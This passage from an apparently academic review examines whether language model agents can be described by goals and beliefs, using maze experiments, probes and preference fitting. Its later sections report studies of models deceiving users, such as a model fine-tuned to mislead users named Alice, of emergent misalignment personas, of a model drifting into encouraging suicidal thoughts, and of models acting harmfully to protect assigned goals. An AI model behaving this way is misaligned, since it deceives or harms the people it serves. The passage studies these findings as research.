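−p log2 p − (1 − p) log2 [(1 − p)/3]

bits per move. The table applies this formula to their results.

| Setting | Optimal moves | Bits per move |
|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 grids | 97.3% | 0.22 |
| 11 × 11 grids | 84.1% | 0.88 |
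| 15 × 15 grids | 78.7% | 1.08 |
| Wall density 0 | 100% | 0.00 |
| Wall density 0.4 | 88.9% | 0.68 |
| Wall density 1 | 66.6% | 1.45 |
| Key and door, both needed | 98.7% | 0.12 |
| Useless key, no door | 97.2% | 0.23 |
| Two equal routes, useless key on one | 76.0% | 1.18 |
| Uniform guessing | 25% | 2.00 |

These figures are approximate, mainly because several moves can be equally good. On an open grid with the goal above and to the right, "up" and "right" are usually both optimal. Knowing the goal narrows four moves down to two, and specifying which of the two is taken can require up to one more bit. The true figure for wall density 0 could therefore be close to one bit instead of zero. A maze without loops has only one route to the goal, so ties don't affect the figure of 1.45.

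The goal predicts moves better than guessing does in every row, but the advantage is much smaller on hard grids. On the 15 × 15 grids, it saves about 0.92 bits per move, before any correction for ties. A 4,000-bit planner would therefore save as many bits as its own length after about 4,400 moves. The 600 runs on these grids would contain that many moves if they averaged eight each.

A mechanism might shorten the description of the agent's moves as much as a goal does. A maze corridor usually has one way forward and one way back, so the rule "keep going and don't hit walls" predicts many moves without a goal. The goal is most useful at junctions. Arghal and colleagues didn't score any such rule, so we don't know how much of the reduction in length depends on the goal.

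Reflecting, rotating or transposing a grid, or swapping the start with the goal, keeps the shortest route the same length. Across 300 pairs of grids, none of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy or success. This is evidence against the idea that the agent used a table of moves for particular cells, and probably against a strong habit of moving right, but not against a rule such as "follow the wall".

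### The useless key

In another set of grids, a locked door blocks the way, and the agent has to fetch a key first. GPT-OSS-20B reached the goal in all 100 runs, and 98.7 percent of its moves were optimal. Arghal and colleagues then removed the door but left the key. This made the task easier, but the share of optimal moves fell slightly, to 97.2 percent. The agent picked up the useless key in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its non-optimal moves took it towards the key.

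Given only the stated goal, a mistake is equally likely to go in any of the three wrong directions, so specifying the direction takes log2 3, or 1.58, bits. Suppose exactly one wrong direction leads towards the key. A rule that gives this direction a probability of 75 percent reduces this to 1.06 bits per mistake on average. Since mistakes are rare, the rule saves only about 15 bits per 1,000 moves. If the rule took 15 bits to state, it would shorten the whole description after about 1,000 moves.

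The 75 percent may overstate the key's influence. If the key is up and to the right, moving either up or right leads towards it. When both moves are wrong, random mistakes would go towards the key two thirds of the time. Arghal and colleagues don't report the share expected by chance.

In a third kind of grid, two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it. The agent picked up the key in 67.3 percent of runs. The goal alone favours neither route, so recording which one the agent took requires one bit per run. A rule that gives the route with the key a probability of 0.673 reduces this to 0.91 bits on average, a saving of only 0.09 bits. Arghal and colleagues also ran the agent on the same grid without the key, but they don't report how often it took the same route there, so some of the preference may come from the layout.

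Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model has learned to associate keys with progress in games. If so, we could add either the reflex "step towards keys" or a second goal of collecting keys to the description. Both would predict much the same moves on these grids, but moving the key further off the route might distinguish them. An agent with the goal should go to a distant key if the detour is short enough, while a reflex to nearby keys would have no effect once the key was out of range.

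### Maps and plans inside the model

Some of the agent's mistakes could be good moves given an inaccurate internal map of the grid. To check this, Arghal and colleagues trained *probes*, small classifiers that predict what is in each cell from the model's activations. The best probe classified about 70 percent of cells correctly, and up to 75.7 percent on 11 × 11 grids. It tended to mark several cells around the agent and the goal, and often missed walls. Its best prediction for the position of the agent or the goal was less than two steps off on average, even on the largest grids.

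Arghal and colleagues then worked out the optimal moves on these decoded maps. On average, 57.9 percent of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid were optimal on the decoded one. They conclude that many failures come from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than weak pursuit of the goal.

This is plausible, but using the decoded maps makes the overall description longer. Averaged over the grid sizes, 86.9 percent of the agent's moves were optimal on the real grid and 82.5 percent on the decoded one, which corresponds to about 0.77 and 0.95 bits per move. The decoded maps explain some mistakes but wrongly predict others where the agent moved correctly. They would also add the length of the probe to the description.

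Arghal and colleagues got higher accuracy than with the real grid when they allowed for up to ten possible positions of the agent and of the goal. But allowing more positions also makes more moves count as correct. If three of the four moves count as correct, specifying which of them the agent made still takes log2 3, or 1.58 bits, even at 100 percent accuracy. A fair test would weight the positions by their probabilities and add up the code length.

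Arghal and colleagues also trained decoders to predict the agent's next ten moves from its activations. The best decoder got the next move right 66.5 percent of the time from activations recorded just after the model finished reasoning, and 41.5 percent of the time from activations recorded before it started. The earlier activations gave better predictions for sequences of five moves or more, but only 7.3 percent of five-move sequences were entirely right, compared with 0.1 percent for guessing. The activations therefore contain some information about later moves, but someone who knew only the grid and the goal could usually predict the next move better than this decoder.

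Finally, they tested whether this information controls the agent's moves by copying in activations from a run with the agent or the goal in a different position. Copying a single layer never changed the chosen move in 456 attempts, while copying all layers at once always did. Finding a map in one layer with a probe therefore doesn't show that the model uses that layer to choose its moves.

### Fitting a utility function to the agent's moves

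The closest published work to a direct application of MEG is *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), in which Okcu, Wang and colleagues recorded 3,194 decisions by GPT-OSS-20B on one 9 × 9 grid with a key and a door. They used inverse reinforcement learning to find a value for each state. As in MEG, a softmax turns these values into move probabilities, and the fitting minimises the code length of the observed moves.

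Okcu and colleagues report accuracy rather than code length. On states held out of the training data, their model predicted 45.2 percent of the moves the agent made after reasoning and 29.2 percent of those it made when forced to answer without reasoning. If mistakes are spread evenly, these accuracies correspond to about 1.86 and 1.99 bits per move, which is hardly better than guessing.

The description isn't short, either. The value of a state is a weighted sum of the model's activations. If the sum uses the same 8,640 activations as the probes, the description must include 8,640 weights. Even at one bit each, the weights take more bits than a plain list of all 3,194 moves, which takes 6,388 bits.

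These results are weak evidence against the agent having a goal. In a separate experiment with a grid of four rooms, the same method predicted 45.4 percent of moves when Okcu and colleagues trained it on the agent's choices, and 96.0 percent when they trained it on an optimal planner's choices. So the activations contain enough information to rank moves well. On the grid with the key and door, the agent's preferred move partway through its reasoning was optimal 76.7 percent of the time, so the simple goal "get to the exit" would probably have predicted the agent's moves much better than the fitted values did.

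Okcu and colleagues didn't test a mechanical description. The closest thing to one for language model agents is ROTE, which Jha and colleagues scored by accuracy on a different task. Other researchers have fitted preferences to a model's answers, for example in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (Jaipersaud and Creager, 2026).

### Consistent and erratic mistakes

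If an agent consistently pursues the wrong goal, it should keep making the same kind of mistake. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to study how advanced AI systems are likely to fail. The researchers give a model the same question at least 30 times and split its error into *bias*, the error of its average answer, and *variance*, the scatter of its answers around that average. Their measure, *error-incoherence*, is the share of the error that comes from variance. It is 0 if a model always gives the same wrong answer, and close to 1 if its answers scatter around the right one.

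Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general knowledge questions, programming tasks and safety questions. Error-incoherence rose as the models reasoned longer or took more actions. Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent than smaller ones on easy questions, but about as incoherent or more so on the hardest ones. The researchers conclude that failures on complex tasks are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

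The result for length is the stronger of the two, although *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the main experiment doesn't establish its cause. Harder questions lead to longer reasoning and could also make answers more scattered. Hägele and colleagues partly address this by comparing long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were much more incoherent, though about equally accurate. But a model may reason for longer on some attempts because it is already confused, so length could be a symptom of that confusion.

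Another problem with the measure is that it depends much more on how often a model is wrong than on whether its mistakes have a pattern. Suppose a model is right 90 percent of the time and otherwise always picks the same wrong option. In the squared-error version of the measure, the bias term is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02, and the variance is 1 − (0.9² + 0.1²) = 0.18. Its error-incoherence is therefore 90 percent, although its mistakes are all the same. If they were spread evenly over three wrong options, the figure would be 93 percent. A model that picked the same wrong option 80 percent of the time and was otherwise right would score only 20 percent.

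*An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) also finds cases where the measure gives unintuitive results, and reports that most conventional measures of consistency show the opposite trend with model size on the same raw data. Replying to the online critique *Anthropic's hot mess paper overstates its case*, the Hot Mess team defended their result for length but accepted that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of their writing overstated the implications for alignment. One team member suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name.

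Graham and colleagues measure consistency differently, by asking a model each question 20 times. Answers may vary because a question is ambiguous or because the model has no preference, so they wrote 175 short, clear questions that are high-stakes or have an obviously desirable answer. Another language model sorts the answers to each question into positions that no agent could sincerely hold together. The score is the entropy of the answers' distribution across these positions. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI averaged 0.06 nats, or about 0.09 bits. Models fine-tuned on narrow data, such as insecure code, averaged 0.10 to 0.85 nats higher. One of these models gave five incompatible identities when asked who it was.

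The ordinary models' low scores don't show that they are consistent in general, because Graham and colleagues designed the test to flag only glaring contradictions. The fine-tuned models' high scores are more informative. Researchers use such models as examples of misaligned agents, but it is hard to attribute a goal to a model that claims a different identity each time.

Both goals and mechanisms can describe a more consistent agent in fewer bits, because neither can average fewer bits per move than the entropy of the agent's choices. If an agent's moves have an entropy of 0.5 bits and a goal predicts them at 1.1 bits per move, the goal misses 0.6 bits per move of regularity that a better description could capture. Arghal and colleagues estimated the entropy of their agent's moves from repeated runs and found that it rose with grid size and wall density. They also measured how far the moves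 were from optimal, but the divergence they used doesn't convert into extra bits, so we can't calculate from their results how many bits per move a goal misses.

A consistent agent isn't necessarily goal-directed, either. Bias, as Hägele and colleagues define it, can come from a wrong goal, a false belief or a fixed habit. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) reports that GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the same goal again 93 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for people and 53 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The rule "choose whatever you chose last time" would predict these repeats as well as a strong preference for one goal would.

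## Predicting language models from attributed beliefs and preferences

A person's belief that it will rain predicts that they will take an umbrella, turn down a bet on sunshine and tell anyone who asks to expect rain. If a few beliefs and preferences likewise predicted a language model's answers to many different questions, they would describe a lot of its behaviour in a few statements.

In *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025), Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman start from *interpretationism*, the view that a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by supposing that it has them and is rational. As Beckmann and Butlin explain in *Where is the Mind?* (2026), these beliefs and desires must be coherent and fairly simple, and we must not divide the system into too many separate minds to make them fit. Goldstein and Lederman conclude that no such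 beliefs and desires predict the behaviour of a model as a whole, meaning one set of weights across all its conversations. A desire to be helpful would therefore have to belong to something narrower, such as the model in a single conversation.

*Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) applies interpretationism to names. If a model coins a name for something new and the name really refers to it, anyone with some confidence in interpretationism has a reason to think that the model has beliefs and intentions. Neither this argument nor the phrase "well enough" specifies how well the attributed beliefs must predict the model's behaviour.

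Predictability alone can't be the standard for attributing beliefs. Wilder, in *Do LLMs have beliefs?*, points out that a system can be perfectly predictable without having any beliefs, and that any behaviour can be rationalised by sufficiently bizarre beliefs, as in Dennett's lectern example. He therefore thinks we need an account of what a rational agent would believe and do, even though neither people nor models are fully rational.

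### One number for sixteen answers

Together with the economist Alex Smolin, Wilder turned this into an experiment. Smolin and Wilder took 500 cases in each of three domains, and each case involves an unknown yes-or-no fact:

- whether a patient in a US health survey has chronic kidney disease
- whether a certain player in a game of Werewolf is secretly a werewolf, given what one other player has seen
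- whether the average outcome of a social science experiment was higher in condition A than in condition B.

Nine language models answered 16 questions about each case. In three of the questions, the model estimates how likely the fact is, as a number, on a five-point scale and as a choice of five ranges. In the other 13 it makes a decision, such as whether to screen the patient. One of these gives no further guidance, and the other 12 specify when to say yes, in three framings with four versions each. For example, a prompt might tell the model to screen if the probability of disease is at least 20 percent. Another offers a bet that gains four points if the patient is ill and loses one otherwise. In a third, missing an ill patient is four times as bad as screening a healthy one. An agent that maximises expected value would use a cut-off of 20 percent in all three.

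The statistical model gives each case a single number z between 0 and 1, interpreted as the language model's degree of belief. The probability that the language model reports varies around z, following a beta distribution with mean z. For a yes-or-no decision j,

logit Pr(a_j = 1 | z) = α_j + β_j · logit(z), with β_j > 0,

where a_j = 1 means yes and logit(p) = ln[p/(1 − p)]. The two remaining answers follow similar curves. Given z, all 16 answers are independent, so z has to account for everything that they have in common.

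Smolin and Wilder fitted the curves on about 64 percent of the cases, used another 16 percent to decide when to stop fitting, and tested on the rest. For each test case, they estimated z from the three likelihood answers to predict the 13 decisions, or from the decisions to predict the likelihood answers. They therefore never used the answers being predicted to estimate z.

For the most capable models, the *concordance*, which is the share of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order, was between 0.8 and 0.95. Guessing would give 0.5. The predictions also explained 60 to 90 percent of the variance in the answers (R²). They were much less accurate for small models, whose answers shifted only weakly toward yes as z rose, with a lot of noise. The strongest models came close to switching from no to yes at a fixed value of z.

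For the best models, the reported probability alone gave over 90 percent of the above-chance concordance that Smolin and Wilder got from using all the other answers. They also checked whether decisions contained information about the true fact beyond what z contained, as they would if a language model screened the sicker of two patients with the same z. The decisions of capable models contained little such information.

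Smolin and Wilder left out any case in which a language model failed to give 16 readable answers. This hardly affects most results, but only 63 percent of the Werewolf cases for Llama 3.1 70B remained.

### New framings and new domains

These predictions rely on curves fitted separately to each question. Smolin and Wilder also tried a stricter version for the 12 decisions with a cut-off τ_j:

logit Pr(a_j = 1 | z) = α + β · [logit(z) − logit(τ_j)].

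Here α and β are the same for every question, so two fitted numbers replace 24. If α is 0, β is 4 and the cut-off is 20 percent, the formula predicts that the language model will screen a patient with z = 0.3 about 90 percent of the time and one with z = 0.1 about 4 percent of the time.

They fitted this version on two framings and tested it on the third, then did the same with domains, and finally changed the framing and domain together. For the most capable models, the concordance stayed close to 1 and R² was roughly 0.6 to 0.8. Predictions for weaker models got considerably worse. These models often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision, which could be a kind of risk aversion. Smolin and Wilder suggest that weaker models may have degrees of belief that they don't hold as probabilities.

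The stricter version is a proper intentional description, because the prompt supplies the goal, z supplies the belief, and the formula assumes that the language model acts more or less well on both. This version also predicts answers to a kind of question it was never fitted to, which is what assessors want an attributed goal to do.

The prompts may have made the models more consistent, because every prompt asks for reasoning before the answer. A capable model can write down an estimate of 12 percent, compare it with a cut-off of 10 percent and say yes. This is a good reason to expect the formula to work on these questions, but there is less reason to expect it to work on decisions that the model makes without stating a probability. Smolin and Wilder leave multi-step tasks to future work.

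### From held-out accuracy to code length

An ideal case shows how much attributing a belief might shorten the description. Listing the 12 decisions with a cut-off takes 12 bits for each case. If a language model uses the same estimate for all of them and applies the cut-offs without error, its decisions depend only on where that estimate falls among 5, 10, 20 and 33 percent. There are then five possible patterns, and specifying one takes about 2.3 bits. Over 500 cases, the list takes 6,000 bits and the beliefs take about 1,160.

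Smolin and Wilder's finding that more flexible models predicted no better comes close to such a count. Fitting noise does not improve predictions on new cases, so testing on held-out cases discourages needless complexity much as a penalty for parameters does. Their main model has 44 fitted numbers for each language model and domain, in addition to z. Giving each case a second latent number raises this to 101. At ten bits each, the 57 added numbers would take 570 bits, and we would also have to state a second number for every case. Under the two-part code, these additions would therefore probably only make the description longer, as would replacing the logistic curves with more flexible ones.

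However, all of these alternatives are some kind of belief, and Smolin and Wilder did not score a mechanical description. A simple one might do well for kidney disease. The patient profile in their appendix lists 12 facts, including age, diabetes and high blood pressure. A rule that adds up points for these and predicts "yes" above some total would be much like the risk scores doctors use, and would not require attributing a belief to anything. In Werewolf, the input is a long conversation with accusations and bluffs, and it is hard to think of a short rule that could replace a belief about who the werewolf is. Testing a mechanical description would therefore be more informative for Werewolf.

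The published scores also can't be converted into bits, because concordance uses only the order of the predictions. If a model gave yes a probability of 0.51 whenever the answer was yes and 0.49 whenever it was no, its concordance would be perfect, but it would save only 0.03 bits per decision. Smolin and Wilder fitted their curves by maximising the probability of the answers, so they could get a code length from the same calculation. One could encode the three likelihood answers first and then use them to predict the 13 decisions. The bits for those three answers would then include the bits needed to state the belief.

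Their equations also include an assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann showed to be unavoidable. The reported probability fixes which end of the scale means "likely", and every β_j must be positive. Without both conditions, a language model that believed the opposite and acted against its beliefs would fit the decisions equally well.

### Beliefs that depend on the reasoning

Language models reason in text before they answer, and the text differs from one attempt to the next. Smolin and Wilder tested whether these differences change the model's belief. They chose 30 cases per domain and had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about each case five times, without committing to a number. They then sampled five probability estimates from each piece of reasoning. Typically, about half of the variation between estimates for the same case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning.

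In a second experiment, they sampled 20 pieces of reasoning per case and asked all 16 questions after each. Answers that followed the same reasoning generally predicted each other better than answers that followed different reasoning, sometimes much better. But answers that followed different reasoning still usually predicted each other better than chance. So instances of the same model tend to have similar beliefs about a case, and each instance moves away from the shared belief as it reasons.

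Whether to give each instance its own belief depends partly on description length. Suppose stating a belief takes 5 bits. For 20 instances, one shared belief takes 5 bits and separate beliefs take 100. Separate beliefs are therefore justified only if they shorten the description of the 320 answers by more than 95 bits, or about 0.3 bits per answer. This makes the requirement not to divide a system too finely a definite one, rather than a matter of taste.

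Philosophers have proposed several other candidates for what holds the beliefs. Beckmann and Butlin reject the physical hardware, because one conversation may run on machines in several cities and one machine may serve many conversations. David Chalmers prefers the whole conversation, even if the provider switches to another model partway through. Beckmann and Butlin find the model in a single conversation a stronger candidate, because a transformer passes much more than the transcript from earlier positions to later ones. When Llama 3 70B predicts the token after the first hundred, it can draw on 64,000 signals from earlier positions, each with 128 numbers. If two models take turns in a conversation, each receives the other's text but not its signals. Beckmann and Butlin therefore expect continuity within each model's part of the conversation but not across the switch.

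For an observer who wants a short description, the internal signals matter only if they make the outputs more predictable. If the second model continued the conversation with the same apparent beliefs as the first, describing the whole conversation with one set of beliefs would take fewer bits than using two.

### Actions that don't follow from beliefs

While Smolin and Wilder compare answers with other answers, Okcu and colleagues compare a model's apparent beliefs with its moves. They tested GPT-OSS-20B on the grid with a key and a door, and used probes to decode the agent's apparent beliefs about where it was, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. They used inverse reinforcement learning to give each state a value. The *belief-action gap* is the expected value of the best move under these beliefs minus the expected value of the move the agent made.

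For example, suppose that the decoded belief gives cell A a probability of 0.8 and cell B a probability of 0.2. Moving up from A or right from B leads to a state worth 1, and all other moves lead to states worth 0. The expected value is 0.8 for moving up and 0.2 for moving right, so if the agent moves right, the gap is 0.6. An agent that knew its position could always get 1. The 0.2 difference between 1 and 0.8 therefore reflects uncertainty, not a failure to act on beliefs.

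The average gap fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 after it. The decoded beliefs also became less certain, so a clearer picture of the grid can't explain the improvement. On states that the probes hadn't been trained on, the share of positions decoded correctly fell from 34.8 to 13.1 percent.

The size of the gap is hard to interpret. Okcu and colleagues fitted one set of values to the moves before reasoning and another to those after it, and neither predicted the moves well. Fitted values tend to be higher for the moves the agent makes, so a better fit can shrink the gap without any change in how the agent uses its beliefs. The probes may also have found less about position after reasoning because the last few tokens before an answer carry other information.

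Their direct questions give clearer evidence because they don't depend on the fitted values. At intermediate points in the agent's reasoning, Okcu and colleagues asked it six questions about the current state and made it choose a move. The preferred move changed 682 times between these points, but the correctness of at least one answer changed in only 14 of these cases. The agent switched from a best move to a worse one in 161 cases, and all six answers remained correct in 66 of them. They also describe three occasions when the agent correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and then walked into it.

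A description that attributes correct beliefs and the goal of reaching the exit would mispredict these moves, and changing the beliefs would not help. The description would also have to allow for moves that follow from neither the beliefs nor the goal. These results are compatible with Smolin and Wilder's, because they come from one fairly small model on a task with many steps, and Smolin and Wilder also found that weaker models were less coherent. But they suggest that beliefs that predict a model's answers may not predict its actions equally well.

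### Context, role-play and reflexes

A model's apparent beliefs can change with a few words of context. Okcu and colleagues took reasoning from one decision and put it after the prompt for another. The forced choice then usually followed the borrowed reasoning. The move matching that reasoning had a probability of 0.60 to 0.67, compared with 0.13 to 0.17 for the move the agent had originally made from that prompt. In another test, they added a sentence stating that the agent's second choice was correct. The agent's preferred move always switched to the suggested one if the agent had given its eventual move a probability below 0.7, and switched 62.5 percent of the time if that probability was at least 0.95. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move in 9.6 percent of cases.

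One could say that the added sentence gave the agent a new belief about which move was best, or that the agent tends to repeat whatever the last sentence recommends. Both descriptions predict the same move on this test, and the second is a short mechanical rule. Adding sentences from sources that the agent has reason to distrust might distinguish the two descriptions.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, face the same problem in deciding which outputs are deceptive. A dog may whine at the door as if it needed to go out, then play in the garden. It may want its owner to believe something false, or it may have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining at a plainly sceptical owner, the second explanation looks better. Similarly, someone can fine-tune a model to give wrong answers to users called Alice. The model misleads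 Alice, but the rule "if the name is Alice, answer wrongly" predicts this at least as well as a wish to mislead her. Smith and colleagues recommend changing what the model has reason to believe in closely related scenarios and checking whether its actions change accordingly. In our terms, the intentional and mechanical descriptions predict different outputs in these scenarios, so they provide the most evidence per test.

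They also think some prompts change a model's beliefs instead of making it lie. If a model contradicts something it said in another context, it may be honest both times. Tests such as MASK, a benchmark that checks a model's statements against the beliefs it expresses elsewhere, could therefore count an honest answer as a lie.

When a model role-plays a dishonest trader in a story, it may be trying to deceive someone, or it may be following an instruction to write a dishonest character. Smith and colleagues regard the question as open, and Dung and Thormann (2026) argue that researchers use the vocabulary of role-play in many, possibly contradictory, ways. The distinction may not matter for predicting what the model writes within the story, since "the trader wants to hide the loss" predicts the same text either way, but it matters for predicting what the model will do outside the story. An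 observer who attributes the goal to the model expects it to persist after the story ends, while one who attributes it to the character does not.

Some personas carry over from one context to another. Beckmann and Butlin discuss *emergent misalignment*, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave like a villain in unrelated conversations. If the villain is coherent, a single change of persona describes many changes in behaviour, which would make the description much shorter. They call the persona broadly coherent, but Graham and colleagues found that models fine-tuned in this way answered less consistently than ordinary ones, so the persona may shorten the description by less than it would if it were fully coherent.

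Personas can also drift within a conversation. In an example from *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B talks to a simulated user in emotional distress. Its activations gradually move away from those typical of the helpful assistant, and it ends up encouraging suicidal thoughts. Someone who had inferred a wish to help from the first few replies would have predicted the later ones badly. Keeping the activations within a safe range reduced the problem, which suggests the drift has an internal cause that an observer could monitor. A description that allows the persona to change would need something like the switching prior that Orseau and colleagues used for changing goals.

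### Fitting preferences to choices

Beliefs predict decisions only together with a goal, and in Smolin and Wilder's experiments the prompt mostly supplied it. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues looked for preferences that models have without being given any. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), they asked language models to choose between pairs of outcomes described in text. They gave each outcome x a utility that varies from one choice to the next, with mean μ_x and variance σ_x², so that

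P(x chosen over y) = Φ( (μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the language model chooses the better outcome 84 percent of the time. They found that such utilities fitted the choices of more capable models better.

Utilities of this kind can make a description much shorter. There are 124,750 pairs among 500 outcomes, so listing one choice for each pair takes 124,750 bits, while stating 500 means and 500 variances at ten bits each takes 10,000. The utilities therefore shorten the description if they save more than about 0.08 bits per choice, which requires predicting about two thirds of the choices correctly. With only 1,000 observed choices, they would lengthen the description even if they predicted every choice correctly, because they could save at most 1,000 bits.

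A rule such as "choose the outcome that sounds more pleasant" could also produce a consistent ranking, and it needs no separate number for each outcome. Forced choices create another difficulty. Suppose a language model always picks the first option, and the questions present every pair in both orders. Each outcome then wins half of its comparisons, so the fitted utilities are all equal and encoding each choice takes a full bit, even though "pick the first option" predicts every choice. The language model would appear indifferent under the utility model, much as a mouse that always turns right gets a MEG score of zero.

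A single utility for each outcome also leaves out the reasons for a choice. The Kempner Institute's *Using Cognitive Models to Reveal Value Trade-offs in Language Models* gives the example of a friend who asks what you think of their awful cake. Your answer depends on how much you care about honesty, politeness and the friend's feelings. A utility for each possible answer would record which you prefer, but it wouldn't predict what you would say about a friend's terrible novel. Weights on the three values might, and you would need fewer weights than utilities.

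Okcu and colleagues fitted preferences to moves instead of answers, but their version of inverse reinforcement learning evaluates each move only by the state it leads to next. It can predict a detour to fetch the key only if the value function increases with every square along the detour. The value function therefore contains the route as well as the goal, so predicting the moves requires almost no planning.

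A mechanical description of the same moves would be short. The agent saw the whole grid at each step but none of its earlier moves, and the grid has only 142 states. A table giving the agent's most common move in each state would take 284 bits, compared with at least 8,640 bits for the weights of the fitted value function. The data contain an average of about 22 moves per state, which is probably enough to fill in most of the table.
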